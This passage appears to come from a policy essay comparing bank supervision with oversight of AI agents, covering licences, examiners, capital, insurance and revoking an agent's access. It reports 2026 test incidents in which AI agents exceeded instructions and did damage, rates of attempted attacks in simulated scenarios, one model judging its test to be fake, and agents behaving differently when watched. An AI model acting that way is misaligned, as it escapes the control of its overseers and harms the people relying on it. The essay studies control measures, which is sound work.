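The remaining assumptions concern the institutions around a bank. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and the authorities can withdraw it. Withdrawing a licence is practical partly because the authorities have a fallback for the customers. When a US bank fails, the FDIC can often move its accounts to another bank over a weekend.

None of the laws in the EU, California or New York described earlier requires a licence to train a frontier model. The European Commission's power to order a model off the EU market is the nearest equivalent. But no authority is prepared to take over a withdrawn model and keep it running for the hospitals and banks that rely on it. The more widely customers use a model, the harder it would be to give that order.

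The Commission's authority is also narrower than a bank supervisor's. An OCC examiner may examine all of a national bank's affairs, including systems that the bank is only testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the lab incidents as the AI Act's first real trial. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' view that the Act's research exemption covers the summer's tests. If they are right, the Commission has no power over the stage at which these agents did their damage. Bloomberg's sources, whom Stanciuc cites, say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

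Outside investigators' access is also temporary, whereas a bank cannot make its examiners leave. METR's agreement to investigate the incidents at Anthropic lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. AISI and Anthropic negotiated terms for sharing transcripts, but AISI still lacked the information about the models' training that it needed to explain their behaviour with confidence.

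The European Commission depends less on developers' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave it documents voluntarily, and when its AI Office found these insufficient, it sent formal requests that covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Legislators could go further and end this difference from banking by placing permanent examiners inside developers, as Amodei has proposed.

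### Capital, failure data and judgement

A bank must also hold capital to cover losses from its mistakes. Under the Basel standards, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets normally needs at least $7 billion of capital. None of the AI laws described earlier requires a developer to hold capital against the harm its models might cause. A developer that caused $20 billion of damage might go bankrupt, and its victims would bear most of the cost.

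Compulsory insurance, like the liability cover US nuclear plants must carry, could fill part of the gap. But an insurer has to estimate how often failures will happen and what they will cost, and it has very little evidence for frontier models. Banks have decades of records on borrowers who defaulted. These records are imperfect guides, as the 2008 crisis showed, but they at least describe people and businesses similar to next year's borrowers.

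A new model may behave differently from its predecessor. In the simulated scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models it rose, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. An insurer that set its premium for GPT-6 Astra using GPT-5.5's record would have charged nothing for this risk. The GPT-6 Astra figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Even without that figure, the rate rose among OpenAI's models.

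Records of how people responded to incidents should stay useful for longer. AISI took three days to notice its agents, and Anthropic took seven months to find its fourth case. Those delays reflect staff, logs and alarms, which change more slowly than models do. If developers had to report their detection and stopping times, an examiner could compare companies within a year or two, long before anyone could estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

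Finally, bank supervision assumes that the supervisor can judge what it sees. Bank examiners often know enough to redo a bank's calculation. With frontier models, much of the expertise belongs to bodies such as AISI and METR, which cannot compel a developer to do anything. The Commission has that power but is still learning to use it. Expertise also has limits. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as the models improved.

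### Attaching the authority to access

A strong reply to most of these difficulties is that intervention authority should attach to permissions, identities and access points rather than to the model. An agent can act only where it has been given access, and a bank can cancel a login without understanding the model behind it. It doesn't matter to the bank whether the weights are public, how many copies exist or whether the agent recognises a test. JPMorgan's controls on its agents already work roughly this way.

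The 2026 incidents support the reply. AISI chose to give its agents internet access, and a configuration mistake gave it to the models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented its incidents. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent agents from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that an agent with more access can do more harm if it exceeds its instructions, and lists financial services among the high-stakes settings.

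But someone has to know about every kind of access the agent has and be able to cancel it. How realistic that is depends on the job.

### Two agents built on the same model

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay invoices. The agent has its own login to the bank's payment system, but it has no browser and cannot run code. When it looks faulty, the head of payments has an engineer disable the login and freeze the queue of pending payments. Both actions are taken within the bank. Payments already sent remain in effect, but the bank has a complete list of them.

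A bookkeeping firm uses the same model for 12 small companies. Its agent has a browser, a rented cloud computer on which it can run code, and 36 passwords, covering each client's bank account, accounting software and email. One morning the firm notices that the agent has paid an invoice nobody recognises.

| What to revoke | Who can do it | What may remain in effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current run | The firm, or the developer by closing the firm's account | Programs the agent started elsewhere |
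| The rented computer | The firm or the cloud company | Files and passwords the agent copied to other places |
| 12 bank passwords | Each client or its bank | Payments already sent, new payees and standing orders |
| 12 accounting passwords | Each client or the software company | Altered records |
| 12 email passwords | Each client or its email provider | Messages already sent and rules that forward new mail |
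| Sessions still open in the browser | Each website | Anything the agent changed while logged in |
| Accounts the agent opened itself | Each website, once somebody finds the account | Posts, files and agreements made in a client's name |

The firm can end the run within a minute. But the agent may have saved the passwords in a program that is still running, so the firm has to treat all 36 as unsafe. If one employee phones the 12 clients in turn and each needs ten minutes to change three passwords, the last client is exposed for two hours.

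Better preparation would make this much shorter. Each client could issue the agent a separate, limited login instead of sharing a password, and the login could expire every 15 minutes unless the firm renewed it. If the firm stopped renewing, every login would stop working within 15 minutes, including copies nobody knew about. Like the throttle on a trading algorithm, this arrangement stops the agent by default.

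Expiring logins don't address the last column of the table, because a standing order keeps paying and a forwarding rule keeps copying a client's mail even after the agent has lost its access. The firm should therefore require human approval whenever the agent sets up something that will outlast its login, and keep a list of these arrangements. If the agent needs four such arrangements a month for each client, that is 48 approvals a month, or a little over two each working day, which is few enough for a person to check properly.

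Even then, nobody has authority over the whole of the second agent. The bookkeeping firm, the developer, the cloud company and the 12 clients each control a part. That is 15 organisations, not counting the banks and the websites. A bank examiner would see only one customer's login and some payments that look normal. She could ask the bank how it would block that login, but neither she nor the bank could order the bookkeeping firm to stop the agent.

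Access controls also protect only those who use them. Someone who downloads a model to attack others controls his copy's permissions and will not revoke them, so each potential victim has to keep the agent out separately.

### Differences of degree and of kind

Many of these problems already occur inside banks, in a milder form.

| Assumption | How it already fails in banks | Difference with general-purpose agents |
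|---|---|---|
| A defined purpose | Staff use a model for something nobody validated it for | Degree |
| A few channels | Staff bypass official systems with emails and private spreadsheets | Degree, though an agent can open new channels much faster |
| Losses in money, partly reversible | Customer data leaks, and instant payments are hard to recover | Degree for most losses, kind for a catastrophe |
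| One operator, one copy | A supplier runs one product for hundreds of banks | Degree while the developer runs the model, kind once the weights are public |
| Same behaviour when watched | Traders hide losses from risk staff | Kind for the validation of models, degree for the supervision of people |

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a bank's licence, examiners or capital requirements. Legislators could fill these gaps in the law, as they once did for banks, but it would still take years to collect failure data and develop experienced supervisors.

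The clearest difference in kind arises with AI models whose weights are public. An examiner who finds that no one can stop a bank's system can ask the bank to appoint someone, but there is nobody she could ask to withdraw a model once its weights are published.

The difference in monitoring is less absolute, because banks have long dealt with people who behave well only when watched. US supervisors have recommended that employees in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks away each year, since a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when somebody else does the work. A bank could likewise hand an agent's work to a different developer's model for two weeks and compare the results. Another copy of the same model might make the same choices and omissions.
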